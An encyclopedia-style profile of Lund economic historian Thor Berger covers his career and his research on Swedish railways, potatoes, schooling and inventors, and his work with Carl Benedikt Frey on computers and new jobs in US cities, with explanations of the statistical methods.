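# Thor Berger, economic historian of technology and work

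## Who is Thor Berger, and what posts has he held?

Thor Berger is a Swedish economic historian at Lund University. He studies how new technologies change economic growth, jobs and social mobility, mostly by using statistics to analyze large sets of historical records. On the university's research portal, he describes an interest in technologies ranging from the potato to nineteenth-century railways to machine learning.

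Economists of technology and work read him partly because he has published on both historical and recent technological change. Between 2016 and 2019 he wrote six journal articles with Carl Benedikt Frey, the Oxford economist best known for an estimate of how many American jobs computers could take over. In the same years he published on Swedish railways, potatoes and village schools. This historical work is relevant to the study of recent technology because a new technology can take generations to have its full effect on a town or a family, and machine learning is too new for anyone to have data covering that long a period.

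He has published articles in economics, history and demography journals, and in *PNAS*, a general science journal. He has also contributed to reports for the European Commission, the OECD, the United Nations and the Swedish Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation.

### Lund and the thesis

Berger earned a BSc (2008–2011), an MSc (2011–2012) and a doctorate in economic history, all at Lund University. His 2020 CV names Kerstin Enflo, Martin Henning and Lennart Schön as his doctoral supervisors. In 2012, he published an article with Enflo and Henning on where Swedish manufacturing was located between 1900 and 1960. It is the oldest item on his staff page at the Lund University School of Economics and Management (LUSEM). He later wrote with Enflo about railways and the growth of Swedish towns, which is also the subject of a chapter in his doctoral thesis.

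That thesis, *Engines of Growth: Essays in Swedish Economic History* (2016), consists of four self-contained papers on the potato, mass schooling and the railways, 170 pages in all. In it, Berger asks what set off Sweden's growth before the First World War.

Sources differ on when Berger received his doctorate. Lund's library record lists his thesis defence on 30 September 2016, at 2:15 p.m. in a room at the Holger Crafoord Centre. His CV and the Swedish Collegium date the PhD to 2017, and the *Thor Berger* page of the Research Institute of Industrial Economics (IFN) in Stockholm, one of his later employers, dates the defence itself to that year. The Lund record is better evidence for the defence date because it gives the time and room, and because the library catalogued the thesis three weeks before the 2016 date. The university may have issued the degree certificate some months later, which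 would make 2017 a fair date for the PhD, but this is a guess.

Nikolaus Wolf of Humboldt University in Berlin was the opponent at Berger's doctoral defence. In Sweden, the opponent is an outside scholar who questions the candidate about the thesis in public. Berger's thesis won the Gino Luzzatto Prize for 2015–17. Wolf had earlier won the same prize for a dissertation on interwar Poland. According to the European Historical Economics Society's *Luzzatto Prize* page, the society gives the award every second year to the best PhD dissertation on European economic history. Berger's thesis also won the dissertation prize of the Swedish Economic History Society, as IFN notes.

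### The Oxford connections

Berger has had three separate ties to Oxford, close enough in time that they are easy to run together.

The longest was with the Oxford Martin School, a research centre at the university, where he was an Associate Fellow from 2015 to 2019. The School had just started a Programme on Technology and Employment with the bank Citi. Its stated aims were to study how technology transforms companies and industries, why some places adapt better than others, and how these changes affect living standards, inequality and social mobility (Oxford Martin School, 2015). The question about places is close to the one Berger was then asking about nineteenth-century Sweden. The School and Citi marked the start of the programme that February with a joint report, the Oxford Martin School's *Technology at Work* (2015). The programme still runs with Citi's support, as *The Oxford Martin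 Programme on the Future of Work*.

Frey led the programme with Michael Osborne. In 2013 the two had written *The Future of Employment*, a working paper famous for the figure of 47 percent. The Oxford Martin School's 2015 announcement described this as a prediction that 47 percent of US jobs could be lost to automation within twenty years. Its *Professor Carl-Benedikt Frey* page now describes the figure as an estimate of the share of jobs "exposed" to automation. The second wording is more careful, since a job can be exposed to automation for decades without being automated.

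Frey also studied at Lund, in economics, history and management. He took a PhD at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in 2011 and then joined the Oxford Martin School. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, he also taught in Lund's Department of Economic History from 2012 to 2014. Berger was a student at Lund in those years, so their partnership quite possibly began there rather than at Oxford. Frey is now an associate professor of AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, directs the Future of Work programme, and remains an Associate Fellow in economic history at Lund.

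Berger's second Oxford affiliation came in 2018, when the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, made him an International Visiting Fellow at the University of Oxford. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at Lund. The British Academy's *Dr Thor Berger* page describes a project on platform work, meaning jobs obtained through an app or website, such as driving for Uber. The project also touched on whether the decline in middle-paid jobs had made it harder for children from low- and middle-income families to move up.

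He was then a visitor at Nuffield College, Oxford's graduate college for the social sciences, in 2019 and again in 2020. These visits were not part of his fellowship at the Martin School, which is a separate institution. Frey is an Economics Associate at Nuffield.

### Stockholm, London and Uppsala

Several of his Swedish posts after the doctorate overlapped. The Swedish Collegium's *Thor Berger* page, the fullest account of his career, lists him as a Wallander Postdoctoral Fellow at Lund and a visiting fellow at the Institute for International Economic Studies (IIES), part of Stockholm University. His CV lists the Wallander fellowship at the IIES. Both can be right if he held the grant through Lund and spent part of the fellowship in Stockholm.

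He also worked as a researcher at IFN, which now lists him as an affiliated researcher. He is a research affiliate in the economic history programme of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a London-based network of economists. Researchers hold such affiliations alongside a university job, so neither suggests that he has left Lund.

The Pro Futura Scientia fellowship gives early-career scholars in the humanities and social sciences five years for research of their own choosing. The Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study, in Uppsala, set up the programme in 1999 with Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation. Swedish universities nominate the candidates, who cannot apply themselves, and about 15 percent get in, according to the Collegium's *Pro Futura Scientia History and Mission*. Fellows stay attached to the nominating university, spend a year to a year and a half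 at the Collegium, and go abroad for another year.

Berger's project for those years is about intergenerational mobility, or how far children's income or occupation departs from their parents'. He plans to trace it over two centuries in Europe and the United States and ask whether periods of technological upheaval made it easier for people to move up or helped keep families where they were.

The Swedish Collegium's account of Berger describes the academic year 2025–26, and in March 2026 its *Pro Futura Scientia Fellows* page still listed him among the programme's current researchers. He is not listed among the fellows in residence for 2026–27, but he may still be in the programme, since fellows spend most of its five years away from Uppsala.

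### Associate professor or associate senior lecturer?

Sources give two titles for Berger's current job at Lund. His faculty lists him as associate senior lecturer (*biträdande universitetslektor*), on a page recent enough to include a 2026 article. The Collegium and IFN call him associate professor. A reader used to American ranks would take these for two different jobs and would probably assume one page is out of date.

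Both can be right, because an associate professorship at Lund is "only a title" and brings no employment with it, according to LUSEM's *Guidelines for application and appointment to associate professor at Lund University* (2024). The title, *docent* in Swedish, certifies competence. The faculty normally expects at least three or four articles in international peer-reviewed journals beyond the thesis, and it uses 800 hours of teaching as a benchmark. A professor from another university usually assesses the application. Few people get the title within three years of the doctorate.

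Associate senior lecturer, by contrast, is a salaried, fixed-term post. Lund University's *Academic titles and employment qualifications* translates it as "assistant professor" and describes it as the first step on the Swedish tenure track. According to the university's guide to academic careers, the post lasts four to six years, and the holder has a right to be assessed for a permanent job as senior lecturer. Berger therefore most likely works as an associate senior lecturer and holds the title of associate professor. He may soon have a permanent post, since fellows are offered a tenured position at the nominating university during the programme, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Pro Futura* page.

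Berger teaches economic history, innovation and quantitative methods at Lund. He was the main advisor to Vinzent Ostermeyer, whose thesis on how Swedish firms grew during industrialisation won the faculty's award for the best doctoral thesis of 2023, as LUSEM reported. For the thesis, Ostermeyer and colleagues at Lund and the IIES digitised a census of Swedish manufacturing that covers individual workshops and factories over their lifetimes. Berger and Ostermeyer published two papers together in 2025, one on steam power and one on the rise of the factory, and Berger also co-wrote the 2026 article describing the data.

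### How a quantitative economic historian argues from cause to effect

A census like that can show that places with a new technology did better than places without it. Much of the craft in Berger's field goes into working out whether the technology was the reason. Railways, for example, often connected places that were already growing fast, as Berger pointed out in a summary of his thesis printed with the prize notice, *Thor Berger won the Gino Luzzatto Dissertation Competition* (2017). Towns with a station would therefore look more prosperous than towns without one even if the trains had no effect.

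A hypothetical example shows one way around this problem. Suppose a historian wants to know whether the telegraph made villages grow. Telegraph companies wired the busy places first, so simply comparing villages with and without a telegraph would not show whether it caused growth. Suppose also that the navy once ran a wire from the capital to a coastal fortress by the straightest route it could find. The villages in between got a telegraph line for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

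This is a natural experiment, a past event that exposed some places or people to a change and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome studied. The historian can compare the villages beside the wire with similar villages a day's walk away. If the first group grew by 12 percent over the next twenty years and the second by 8 percent, being beside the wire added 4 percentage points to growth.

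That is not yet the effect of having a telegraph office. Some villages on the route never opened one, and some villages far from it paid for their own connection, probably because they were doing well already. Say 60 percent of the villages beside the wire had an office, against 10 percent of the others. Closeness to the wire can now serve as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause, which lets the historian separate cause from correlation. Being close raised the share of villages with an office by 50 percentage points, or 0.5, and it raised growth by 4 points. Divide the second number by the first:

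4 ÷ 0.5 = 8

So an office added about 8 percentage points of growth, at least in the villages that opened one because the wire happened to pass.

The arithmetic is simple, and critics of such studies question the assumptions. If the navy also built a road along the wire, the road may have caused some of the growth, which would make the 8 too high. If the straight route followed a fertile valley, the villages on it were different from the start. Historians can look for this by comparing how the two groups were growing before the wire arrived. A road is harder to detect because no calculation will reveal it, so somebody has to know the archives. If shopkeepers moved from the villages off the route to the villages on it, some of the measured growth is only relocation.

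In his thesis, Berger used the building of the Swedish state railways as a natural experiment, since the lines crossed some towns and parishes on the way to other destinations. In the prize summary, he wrote that the lines had "randomly" traversed these places; the quotation marks are his.

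## What has he found about technology and growth in Swedish history?

In the early nineteenth century, Swedish workers earned much less than British, French or German workers, and more than nine in ten Swedes lived off agriculture. A hundred years later, Sweden was an industrial country on its way to becoming one of the richest in the world. The four papers in Berger's thesis are about possible causes of that change.

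Berger compares places within Sweden, partly because the gaps between them were wide. He calculates that income per head in 1860 was 3.4 times as high in the richest Swedish region as in the poorest. That gap was larger than the one between the United Kingdom and Sweden, since the United Kingdom was 2.3 times as rich.

### Which towns got the early railways

Berger and Kerstin Enflo's paper on railways and towns is the most thorough of the four. Its argument relies on how Sweden chose its first railway routes.

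In 1845 Count Adolf von Rosen, a naval officer, proposed a national railway network that private companies would pay for and run, but he could not raise the money. The Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, decided in 1853–54 that the state would build the main lines, and another naval officer, Nils Ericson, took charge of the work in 1855.

Ericson wanted to join Stockholm to the other two big port cities, Gothenburg and Malmö. For military reasons he kept the lines away from the coast, and he routed them through districts that lacked good transport. Many historically important towns got no railway, and critics complained of his "horror of waterways and towns". The Riksdag rejected his full plan in 1857 and local politicians then fought over the remaining routes, but the lines in place by 1870 followed his plan closely. By then, fewer than a third of Swedish towns had a railway, and fewer than half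 of the twenty largest did.

Hence the natural experiment: a small inland town could get trains in the 1860s just because it lay between Stockholm and Gothenburg.

### How much the towns grew

Berger and Enflo studied 81 towns that already held charters in 1840. They left out Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö because every railway plan ended there. By 1870, 22 of the 81 towns were connected to the railway network.

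Berger and Enflo's main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same years. Between 1855 and 1870, towns with an early railway grew by about 51 percent on average, and the others by about 22 percent. After allowing for lasting differences between towns and growth common to all of them, they estimated that an early railway raised a town's population by 27 percent relative to towns without one.

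The connected towns might have grown faster than the others anyway. Berger and Enflo describe them as "slightly larger" to begin with, but by their own figures, the typical connected town had nearly twice the population of the typical unconnected town in 1855. It had also been growing a little faster, at 1.7 percent a year against 1.3, although that difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

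To address this, they first kept only 46 towns that had been similar in size, growth, location and jobs before the railways, and the effect came out slightly higher. They also drew straight lines between the places the network had to reach, and used whether a town lay within 10 km of those lines as an instrumental variable. They then used von Rosen's and Ericson's plans in the same way. The instrumental-variable estimates were all 54 percent or more, about twice the original figure.

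Berger and Enflo take the higher numbers as a sign that the state had favoured towns with poor prospects, which would make 27 percent too low. That may be right, but the straight-line estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 3 percent to more than 130 percent. The estimates based on the old plans are more precise, but von Rosen had private investors to please and may have picked promising towns, so 27 percent is the safer figure.

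Their most convincing check is of towns that the early railways missed. Some lay on routes that von Rosen or Ericson had proposed but that were still unbuilt in 1870, often because of quarrels in the Riksdag. Others lay near the straight lines but got no train, or got one only in the 1870s. If the chosen routes had simply run through promising country, these towns should have done well too, but none of these groups grew measurably faster than the rest.

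In *Locomotives of Local Growth* (2014), an earlier version of the study, Berger and Enflo wrote that the railways had spread "quasi-randomly" across towns. They dropped the word from the abstract of the journal article, which was sensible because the connected towns were much bigger at the start.

### New growth, or growth from the next town?

Much of the gain seems to have come at the expense of other towns. Berger and Enflo examined this by changing the towns they used for comparison:

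| Unconnected towns in the comparison | Extra growth of connected towns |
|---|---|
| More than 10 km from the network | about 26 percent |
| More than 60 km | about 14 percent |
| More than 90 km | about 1 percent |

The connected towns outgrew nearby towns but not distant ones, so Berger and Enflo concluded that people and business had mostly moved to the railway from towns close by.

The shrinking gap supports them, but a gap of almost zero is odd, because relocation alone should leave the connected towns somewhat ahead of the distant ones. If a hundred families leave a town without a station for a neighbouring town that has one, their new town moves ahead of both the town they left and a faraway town that nobody entered or left.

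The distant towns may have been growing for unrelated reasons, since many lay on the coast and northern Sweden was having a timber boom. When Berger and Enflo allowed for location, including the coast and the major lakes, the gap beyond 90 km rose to about 5 percent. The margin of error is wide enough to include a gain of 20 percent.

A comparison between towns is also weak evidence about Sweden as a whole, because the 81 towns held only about 6 percent of the population in 1855. Railways may have drawn people from the countryside into towns everywhere, which would increase the population of both groups of towns and leave the difference between them unchanged.

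### What remains today

The early towns soon lost their advantage in transport. By 1900 more than four-fifths of the towns that had at first missed out had a railway too, and as early as 1890 the latecomers had more lines per inhabitant than the early towns. Yet the later lines made no measurable difference to a town's size, and the early towns stayed larger. Compared with towns that had started out similar, they were about 69 percent larger in 1900 and roughly twice as large in 1960. In the introduction to his thesis, Berger puts the gap today at about 60 percent. The 2010 estimate behind that figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 10 to 150 percent.

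One possible reason is that old investments keep people in place. A town that built a lot of housing in the 1880s will keep residents until the housing wears out. The other is path dependence, in which an early accident affects outcomes long after its cause has gone. Firms want to be near workers and customers, who want to be near firms, so a town that grows larger than others early on can stay larger.

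Berger and Enflo found little evidence that old investments explain why towns with an early railway are still larger than others. Houses in these towns were not cheaper than in other towns of the same size. They would have been if the towns had built too many. The towns did have slightly more housing from before 1921 than others of their size, but housing that old made up only 7 percent of the average town's stock. Schools, telephones, electricity and factory jobs around 1900 each explained at most about 8 percent of the modern gap in population.

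Berger and Enflo favour path dependence because they ruled out other explanations, but they grant that something they could not observe might be responsible.

The small size of Swedish towns probably mattered. In 1800 only three had more than 10,000 inhabitants, so a modest boost to growth could change how towns ranked by size. Berger leaves open whether a new railway line could do the same today.

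### Railways in the countryside

In his paper on rural Sweden, Berger compared 1,635 parishes in 1850 and 1900. Population grew about 12 percent more in parishes within 10 km of a state trunk line than in parishes farther away. The share of workers in industry also rose by about 3 percentage points more, a sizeable difference given that the average parish's share was 21 percent in 1900.

Berger also tested whether planners had routed the lines through places that were already likely to grow. Parishes near the lines had been no more industrial than others beforehand, and using straight-line routes as an instrument gave similar results. He found little sign that industry had simply moved from nearby parishes, since leaving out parishes 10 to 20 km from the tracks did not change the estimate for industry.

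But the new industrial jobs went almost entirely to parishes that already had some industry in 1850. Parishes without any gained nothing measurable from the line, although state planners had hoped to bring industry to such places.

Berger ended the thesis version by suggesting that railways may have mattered less for spreading industry than commonly believed. In the abstract of the 2019 article, *Railroads and rural industrialization*, he was more positive and called the railway an important factor in Sweden's rapid catch-up. Both can be true, since a railway can speed up a country's industry while leaving its poorest parishes behind.

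### Potatoes and schools

Sweden's population nearly doubled between 1750 and 1850 while wages stagnated. In 1833 the poet Esaias Tegnér attributed the growth to "peace, the vaccine, and the potato". Swedish historians have repeated the line ever since, but nobody had measured how much the potato contributed.

In *Adopting a new technology*, Berger (2018) attributed one-tenth of Sweden's population growth between 1800 and 1850 to the potato. Because a growing population might also have turned to potatoes to feed itself, he used United Nations data on soil and climate to compare places where potatoes grow well with places where they do not, before and after Swedes began planting them widely around 1800. From about that date, population grew faster in the areas suited to potatoes, mainly because people there had more children.

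Because good potato land might just be good farmland, Berger accounted for how well barley, rye and wheat would grow in each place. Land suited to those grains overlapped only moderately with land suited to potatoes. Potatoes at least doubled the output of an acre, but he found that they had no lasting effect on income per head. In the long run, the extra food supported a larger population.

About 90 percent of Swedes could read by 1850, even though the country was poor and only about one person in ten could vote in local elections. Votes depended on income and land, and a rich landowner could hold any number of them. Economists often expect landowners with this much power to block spending on schools for the poor.

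Andersson and Berger (2019) studied more than 2,000 local governments in *Elites and the expansion of education in nineteenth-century Sweden*. They found that spending on elementary schools was higher where political power was more unequal, even where one landowner could legally decide everything alone.

Elites may have lived in places that would have spent more on schools anyway. In the thesis version, Jens Andersson and Berger compared municipalities within the same county or district, and also used farmland quality as an instrument for concentrated landownership. The local comparisons are easier to trust than the instrument, because good soil could also have raised school spending by making a place richer, regardless of who owned the land. They found little sign that landowners were paying to meet a local need for skilled workers, which fits historians' view that landowners' motives were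 not mainly economic.

### Who the inventors were

Berger later extended his work on railways to patenting in *Making a Market* (2023), written with David Andersson and Erik Prawitz. In *Collaboration and Connectivity* (2024), he and Prawitz used patent records to study how inventors worked together.

In a third paper, *Inventors among the Impoverished Sophisticate*, Berger and Prawitz (2024) linked all Swedish patent records from before the First World War to the census to find out who the inventors were. A small industrial elite, near the top in wealth, education and social standing, accounted for most of the rise in innovation. Children from privileged families were also much more likely than others to become inventors. These differences existed even though Sweden was very well schooled for such a poor country, a combination that led the economic historian Lars Sandberg to call it an "impoverished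 sophisticate."

Some middle- and working-class children did become inventors, and those who did moved up in society. The evidence that inventing caused their rise is weaker, since anyone who overcame the barriers to becoming an inventor was probably unusual and might have risen in another trade.

The study describes who took out patents, but it is harder to say whether education costs, a lack of contacts in industry, or patenting costs kept everyone else out. Patent records also miss unpatented inventions, and a mechanic who improved a machine at work may have had little reason to apply.

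### Factories and steam

Sweden was slow to adopt steam power, and in the first half of the nineteenth century it used far less than other European countries. Railways may partly explain its later spread. In their railway study, Berger and Enflo found that in 1870, manufacturing establishments in towns with an early railway were substantially larger than those elsewhere, used more steam engines, and were more likely to belong to incorporated companies.

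Incorporation could have helped firms buy steam engines, which were a large expense that firms had to meet before earning anything back. A Swedish law of 1848 had introduced limited liability, which let people invest in a company without risking everything they owned. But a comparison of towns in a single year cannot show whether incorporation helped firms buy engines, or whether firms that were already doing well both incorporated and bought engines.

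Berger turns from towns to firms in his two 2025 papers with Vinzent Ostermeyer, *Firm Survival and the Rise of the Factory* and *Institutional Innovation and the Adoption of New Technologies*. The second paper is about institutional change and steam.

Research of this kind needs records like the manufacturing census that Ostermeyer and his colleagues digitised. In *Historical manufacturing census of Sweden*, Almås, Berger and colleagues (2026) report that the census covers nearly all Swedish manufacturing from 1863 to 1900 and records each establishment's location, number of workers and value of production. They checked the reliability of the figures against other sources from the period. As far as they know, the data are among the earliest annual records of individual establishments in the world.

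If a town on a railway gained 200 factory workers, the census, unlike a population count, could show whether an old ironworks had expanded or three new workshops had opened. Historians could also look for relocation by checking whether workshops closed in nearby towns as others opened beside the line. However, the records start a little too late to give figures for the towns along the Stockholm to Gothenburg railway before it opened in 1862.

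## What did he and Carl Benedikt Frey find about computers and new jobs?

Computers reached all of urban America within about two decades, but some cities gained far more from them than others. Berger and Frey tried to explain why by looking at where new kinds of jobs appeared.

In *Did the Computer Revolution shift the fortunes of U.S. cities?* (2016), they found that new jobs in the 1970s leaned towards routine tasks, which follow rules explicit enough for a programmer to code. After 1980, new jobs mainly called for abstract skills, such as problem-solving, analysis, management and complex communication, and more of these jobs appeared in cities where many people already had those skills. An earlier version, the working paper *Technology Shocks and Urban Evolutions*, sets out the method step by step and calls abstract skills "cognitive".

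### How they counted new work

In these papers, "new work" means jobs whose titles did not appear in the previous edition of an official list of occupations. The economist Jeffrey Lin had already compared editions of the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and found 1,152 new titles between 1965 and 1977, and another 830 by 1991. For the 1990s he used a Census Bureau index, which gained 840 titles. Official notes on the changes help distinguish new jobs from renamed ones.

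By the 1990s, eight of the ten occupations with the highest share of new titles were directly connected to computers. Some earlier cases are harder to interpret. Two-thirds of the titles for parking lot attendants were new in 1991. Berger and Frey link this to the digital parking meter, a guess based on the meter arriving at about the same time as the title "parking lot signaler".

These figures are shares of job titles, and a new title may have very few people in it. In *How the Computer Revolution Changed US Cities* (2016), a news report on the published paper, Nextgov wrote that 75 percent of agricultural engineering *jobs* in 1980 had not existed in 1970, but that figure refers to job titles.

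Berger and Frey then scored each occupation by how much abstract work it involved relative to other work. The 1977 dictionary rates jobs on many kinds of task, and they combined some of its ratings into three numbers for each occupation:

score = ln(abstract) − ln(routine) − ln(manual)

Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, so the score depends on the ratios between ratings. A made-up job rated 8 for abstract work, 2 for routine work and 2 for manual work scores ln(8 ÷ 4), or about 0.7. Swapping the first two ratings lowers the score to ln(2 ÷ 16), or about −2.1. Financial managers, scientists and lawyers score high, while dressmakers and stamping-press operators score low. Berger and Frey classed the highest-scoring occupations as abstract. These occupations accounted for about a quarter of workers in 1970.

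In the 1970s, occupations with more routine work gained more new job titles, and abstract work made no clear difference. In the 1980s and 1990s, the link with routine work disappeared and a link with abstract work emerged. Berger and Frey call this a "sharp reversal", which is a bit strong for occupations, because the link with routine work in the 1970s was weak and the combined score did not predict new titles in that decade. The change is much clearer across industries.

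Their explanation is that computers had at first created work for clerks. Reservation clerks at distant terminals were increasingly connected to a computer, and data-entry clerks switched from punch cards to screens. The personal computer then brought word processing and spreadsheets, which replaced typists and people who did repetitive calculations. The number of computers in use rose from 3.1 million to 51.3 million during the 1980s. Industries where more people used a computer at work also had more new job titles, although this is only a correlation.

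### Cities before and after 1980

Berger and Frey ranked 363 cities by the share of workers in abstract occupations in 1970, before the personal computer could have affected it. In the 1970s, the cities with more abstract work got slightly less new work than the others. After 1980 they got more, and the gap widened in the 1990s.

Pottsville, a Pennsylvania city that had depended on coal and textiles, was among the quickest to gain new work before the personal computer arrived and among the slowest afterwards. Champaign, Illinois, showed the opposite pattern.

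The main estimate is that each extra percentage point of abstract jobs in 1970 raised the share of a city's workers in new work by 0.156 percentage points after 1980. In the working paper, Berger and Frey apply this to San Francisco and to Indiana, a small city in western Pennsylvania. Abstract jobs made up 30 percent of employment in San Francisco in 1970 and 14 percent in Indiana:

(30 − 14) × 0.156 ≈ 2.5

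In 2000, 7.4 percent of San Francisco's workers were in new work, compared with 2.7 percent of Indiana's. The difference in skills thirty years earlier would explain 2.5 points of that 4.7-point gap, or 53 percent. Nextgov reported that the published study covered 321 cities, so its estimates may not match these exactly.

The 53 percent figure is rough. Berger and Frey's method removes lasting differences between cities, so the 0.156 estimate applies to how much the gap should have widened since the 1970s. Comparing it with the whole gap in 2000 is only right if there was no gap between the two cities at the start. The estimate also averages two decades. A separate estimate for the 1990s, which allows for other differences between cities, is 0.243 and would explain 3.9 points of the gap.

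A more serious concern is that abstract skills may just be another name for education. With the usual controls, such as population and manufacturing jobs, the estimate is 0.202. It falls by almost a third, to 0.140, when Berger and Frey also control for the share of college graduates, though they say this makes little difference. When they compare workers of similar age, education and broad industry, it is only 0.070. They regard that as a lower bound, since new jobs may have drawn educated people to these cities. Even so, much of the pattern seems to come from who lived in a city and which industries employed them.

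A city with 10 percentage points more abstract work in 1970 also gained about 18 percent more population after 1980, relative to its earlier path. Wages in such cities rose more slowly than elsewhere during the 1970s and faster afterwards.

Unlike the railway routes, this is not a natural experiment, because cities did not acquire abstract skills for reasons unrelated to their later development. Berger and Frey have to assume that, without computers, San Francisco and Pottsville would have kept developing as before. They found similar results inside and outside the Sun Belt, and in cities with many or few factory jobs. That rules out some rival explanations, but other changes after 1980 could also have favoured educated cities.

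The economists David Autor and David Dorn had earlier found that cities with a lot of routine work invested more in computers. Berger and Frey think that finding and their own are both right, despite the apparent conflict, because firms in routine cities bought computers to replace people, while firms in abstract cities used them to do new kinds of work.

### Industries that did not exist in 2000

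In *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century* (2015), Berger and Frey turned from jobs in the 1980s to industries in the 2000s. They compared the Census Bureau's industry indexes for 2000 and 2010, each with more than 21,000 titles, and found 283 titles in the 2010 index that were not in the earlier one.

Berger and Frey then went through the new industry titles by hand to find the ones that existed because of new technology. They removed old activities that were new only to the list, such as yam production, added in 2010, and flea markets, which date from 1873 in America. They also removed government bodies, such as the Department of Homeland Security, and old industries that the Bureau had split or reclassified. That left 71 new industries, including video streaming, social networking, online auctions and wind farms. More than 70 percent of the 71 were digital.

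Only about 0.5 percent of American workers were in these industries in 2010. The share was 1.8 percent in San Jose, which includes Silicon Valley, and 0.2 percent in Grand Rapids, Michigan. The workers were unusually well educated and earned about twice the median wage. "Recent technological progress has favoured skilled workers," Berger said in the Oxford Martin School's *Wealth creation, not job creation is impact of tech industries* (2015).

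Cities with more college graduates in 2000 had a larger share of workers in new industries ten years later. Each additional percentage point of graduates was associated with another 0.019 percentage points of workers in new industries, after controlling for state differences and other city characteristics. But graduates may move to places that are already good for business, so Berger and Frey looked for an instrumental variable.

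They used a city's distance to the nearest land-grant college as an instrument for its share of graduates. Under the Morrill Act of 1862, the federal government gave the states public land to pay for these colleges, many of which opened in rural areas. Cities near one still have more graduates, and the founders could not have anticipated social networks. With this instrument, the estimate fell to 0.013. At that rate, a city with 10 percentage points more graduates would have 0.13 percentage points more of its workers in new industries, which is sizeable next to the national figure of 0.5 percent.

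Berger and Frey conclude that the simple comparison probably exaggerates the effect of education, but the evidence for that is thin. The margin of error on the estimate with the instrument, 0.013, runs from almost zero to about 0.025, which includes the simple comparison's 0.019. When they allow for the number of colleges in each city today, the estimates with and without the instrument are both 0.018.

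The instrument also has a weakness. Land-grant institutions include the University of California, Berkeley, and MIT, whose laboratories may have helped create new industries directly, regardless of how many graduates lived nearby. Berger and Frey found that being close to a land-grant college did not matter once they accounted for graduates, which is reassuring but cannot rule out a direct effect.

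They also asked whether educated cities invent new technologies or make better use of other people's. Controlling for patents reduced the estimate from 0.019 to 0.014, so most of the link remained. They took this as tentative support for the second explanation. However, patents are a poor record of invention in software and online services, so local invention may matter more than this result suggests.

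The law can also affect whether skilled people move into new work. In *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), Berger and Frey studied clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor after they leave. Michigan did not enforce these clauses until 1985, when legislators accidentally repealed its ban. Technical professionals there then became more likely than similar workers in other states to switch industries, and those who switched earned less. Fewer workers moved into new types of jobs. Berger and Frey explain that people left their own field to avoid being sued. Carlino (2021), in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?*, used the same change in the law and found little support for the common view that enforcement holds back startups. The two results are compatible, since enforcement can push engineers into jobs that suit them less well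 without reducing the number of new firms.

### Does a new title mean a new job?

Berger and Frey had to estimate how many people in San Francisco held new jobs, because the census data give a worker's occupation but not the exact title. They followed Lin in assuming that workers are spread evenly across the titles within each occupation, and they made the same assumption about industries.

Suppose an industry has 100,000 workers and 20 job titles, two of them new. The method gives an estimate of 10,000 people in new work. That is far too low if the new titles belong to a booming business that employs 30,000, and far too high if they belong to a small niche that employs 500.

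Berger and Frey accept that the assumption is probably wrong but think it does little harm when they compare cities. But the share of new titles in each occupation is a national figure, so a city's score for new work depends entirely on its mix of occupations. After 1980, abstract occupations gained more new titles across the country, so any city with many people in those occupations would score well, even if its own employers had created nothing new. The finding about cities therefore follows in part from the finding about occupations. The growth in population and wages is better evidence that something changed in the cities themselves, because it does not rely on job titles.

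New job titles also don't capture changes within existing jobs. A secretary who stopped typing letters and started running a database might have kept the same title for decades.

The 0.5 percent figure became the best-known result of the two city papers. In *Digitalization, Jobs, and Convergence in Europe* (2016), a report for the European Commission, Berger and Frey compared it with Lin's estimates that 8.2 percent of American workers moved into new jobs in the 1980s and 4.4 percent in the 1990s. They saw a downward trend, but warned in a footnote that the figures are not directly comparable.

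The footnote deserves more weight than the trend because Lin counted new occupations of every kind, whereas the 0.5 percent covers only industries that arose from technology. A data analyst at an old insurance company could be in new work by Lin's definition but would not be in a new industry. Lin's two figures also cover different lengths of time, since the lists for the "1980s" are fourteen years apart and those for the 1990s are ten. Per year, the figures fall from about 0.6 percent of workers to a little over 0.4 percent.

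Later research gives a much larger number. In *New Frontiers*, published in 2024, David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 held jobs with titles that had appeared since 1940. Much of the difference comes from the longer period. If old jobs gave way to new ones at a steady rate, 60 percent over 78 years works out to about 11 percent a decade. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to what the researchers counted. Autor and colleagues included new occupations in old industries and jobs that technology had not created, while Berger and Frey threw out three-quarters of the new industry titles they found.

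So the 0.5 percent figure shows that the new digital industries themselves employed few people, but it cannot show that the American economy had almost stopped producing new kinds of work. Autor and colleagues also support the earlier finding about 1980. They found that new work before then appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and office jobs, and afterwards mostly in well-paid professions, with a smaller amount in low-paid services.

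### What they told governments, and what AI has changed

Berger and Frey repeated these findings in several policy reports. They had also written a chapter, "Bridging the skills gap", for *Technology, globalisation and the future of work in Europe* (2015), a collection from the British think tank IPPR.

In *Future Shocks and Shifts* (2015), written for the OECD, they expected computers to replace mostly low-skilled workers over the following decade, and skilled jobs to remain fairly safe. They thought people with exceptional social and creative skills would still have work in 2030. They recommended that schools teach "fusion skills", a mix of creative, entrepreneurial and technical abilities that would help people move into new occupations.

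In the same report, Berger and Frey give a good reason to doubt forecasts of this kind. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane judged that a computer would not be able to drive a car without human help, and within a few years Google had shown that it could. Berger and Frey use this example to show how quickly the limits of automation can move, but they then rely on limits of their own when they name art directors, fashion designers and microbiologists as people unlikely to be out of work soon. AI can now produce illustrations and clothing designs on request. Originality is therefore a less clear barrier to automation than it seemed in 2015, though this does not mean art directors have lost their jobs.

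In *Structural Transformation in the OECD* (2016), Berger and Frey found no evidence that computers had so far reduced the overall demand for workers, because health care, government and personal services had kept hiring. They expected machine learning and robotics to reach those sectors too and raise productivity, but said that whether most people benefited would depend on policy.

In work for the European Commission, Berger and Frey proposed a centre in every region to teach basic digital skills and help firms adopt new technology. They also wanted a single European website for digital jobs, so that governments could see which skills employers were short of without relying on forecasts.

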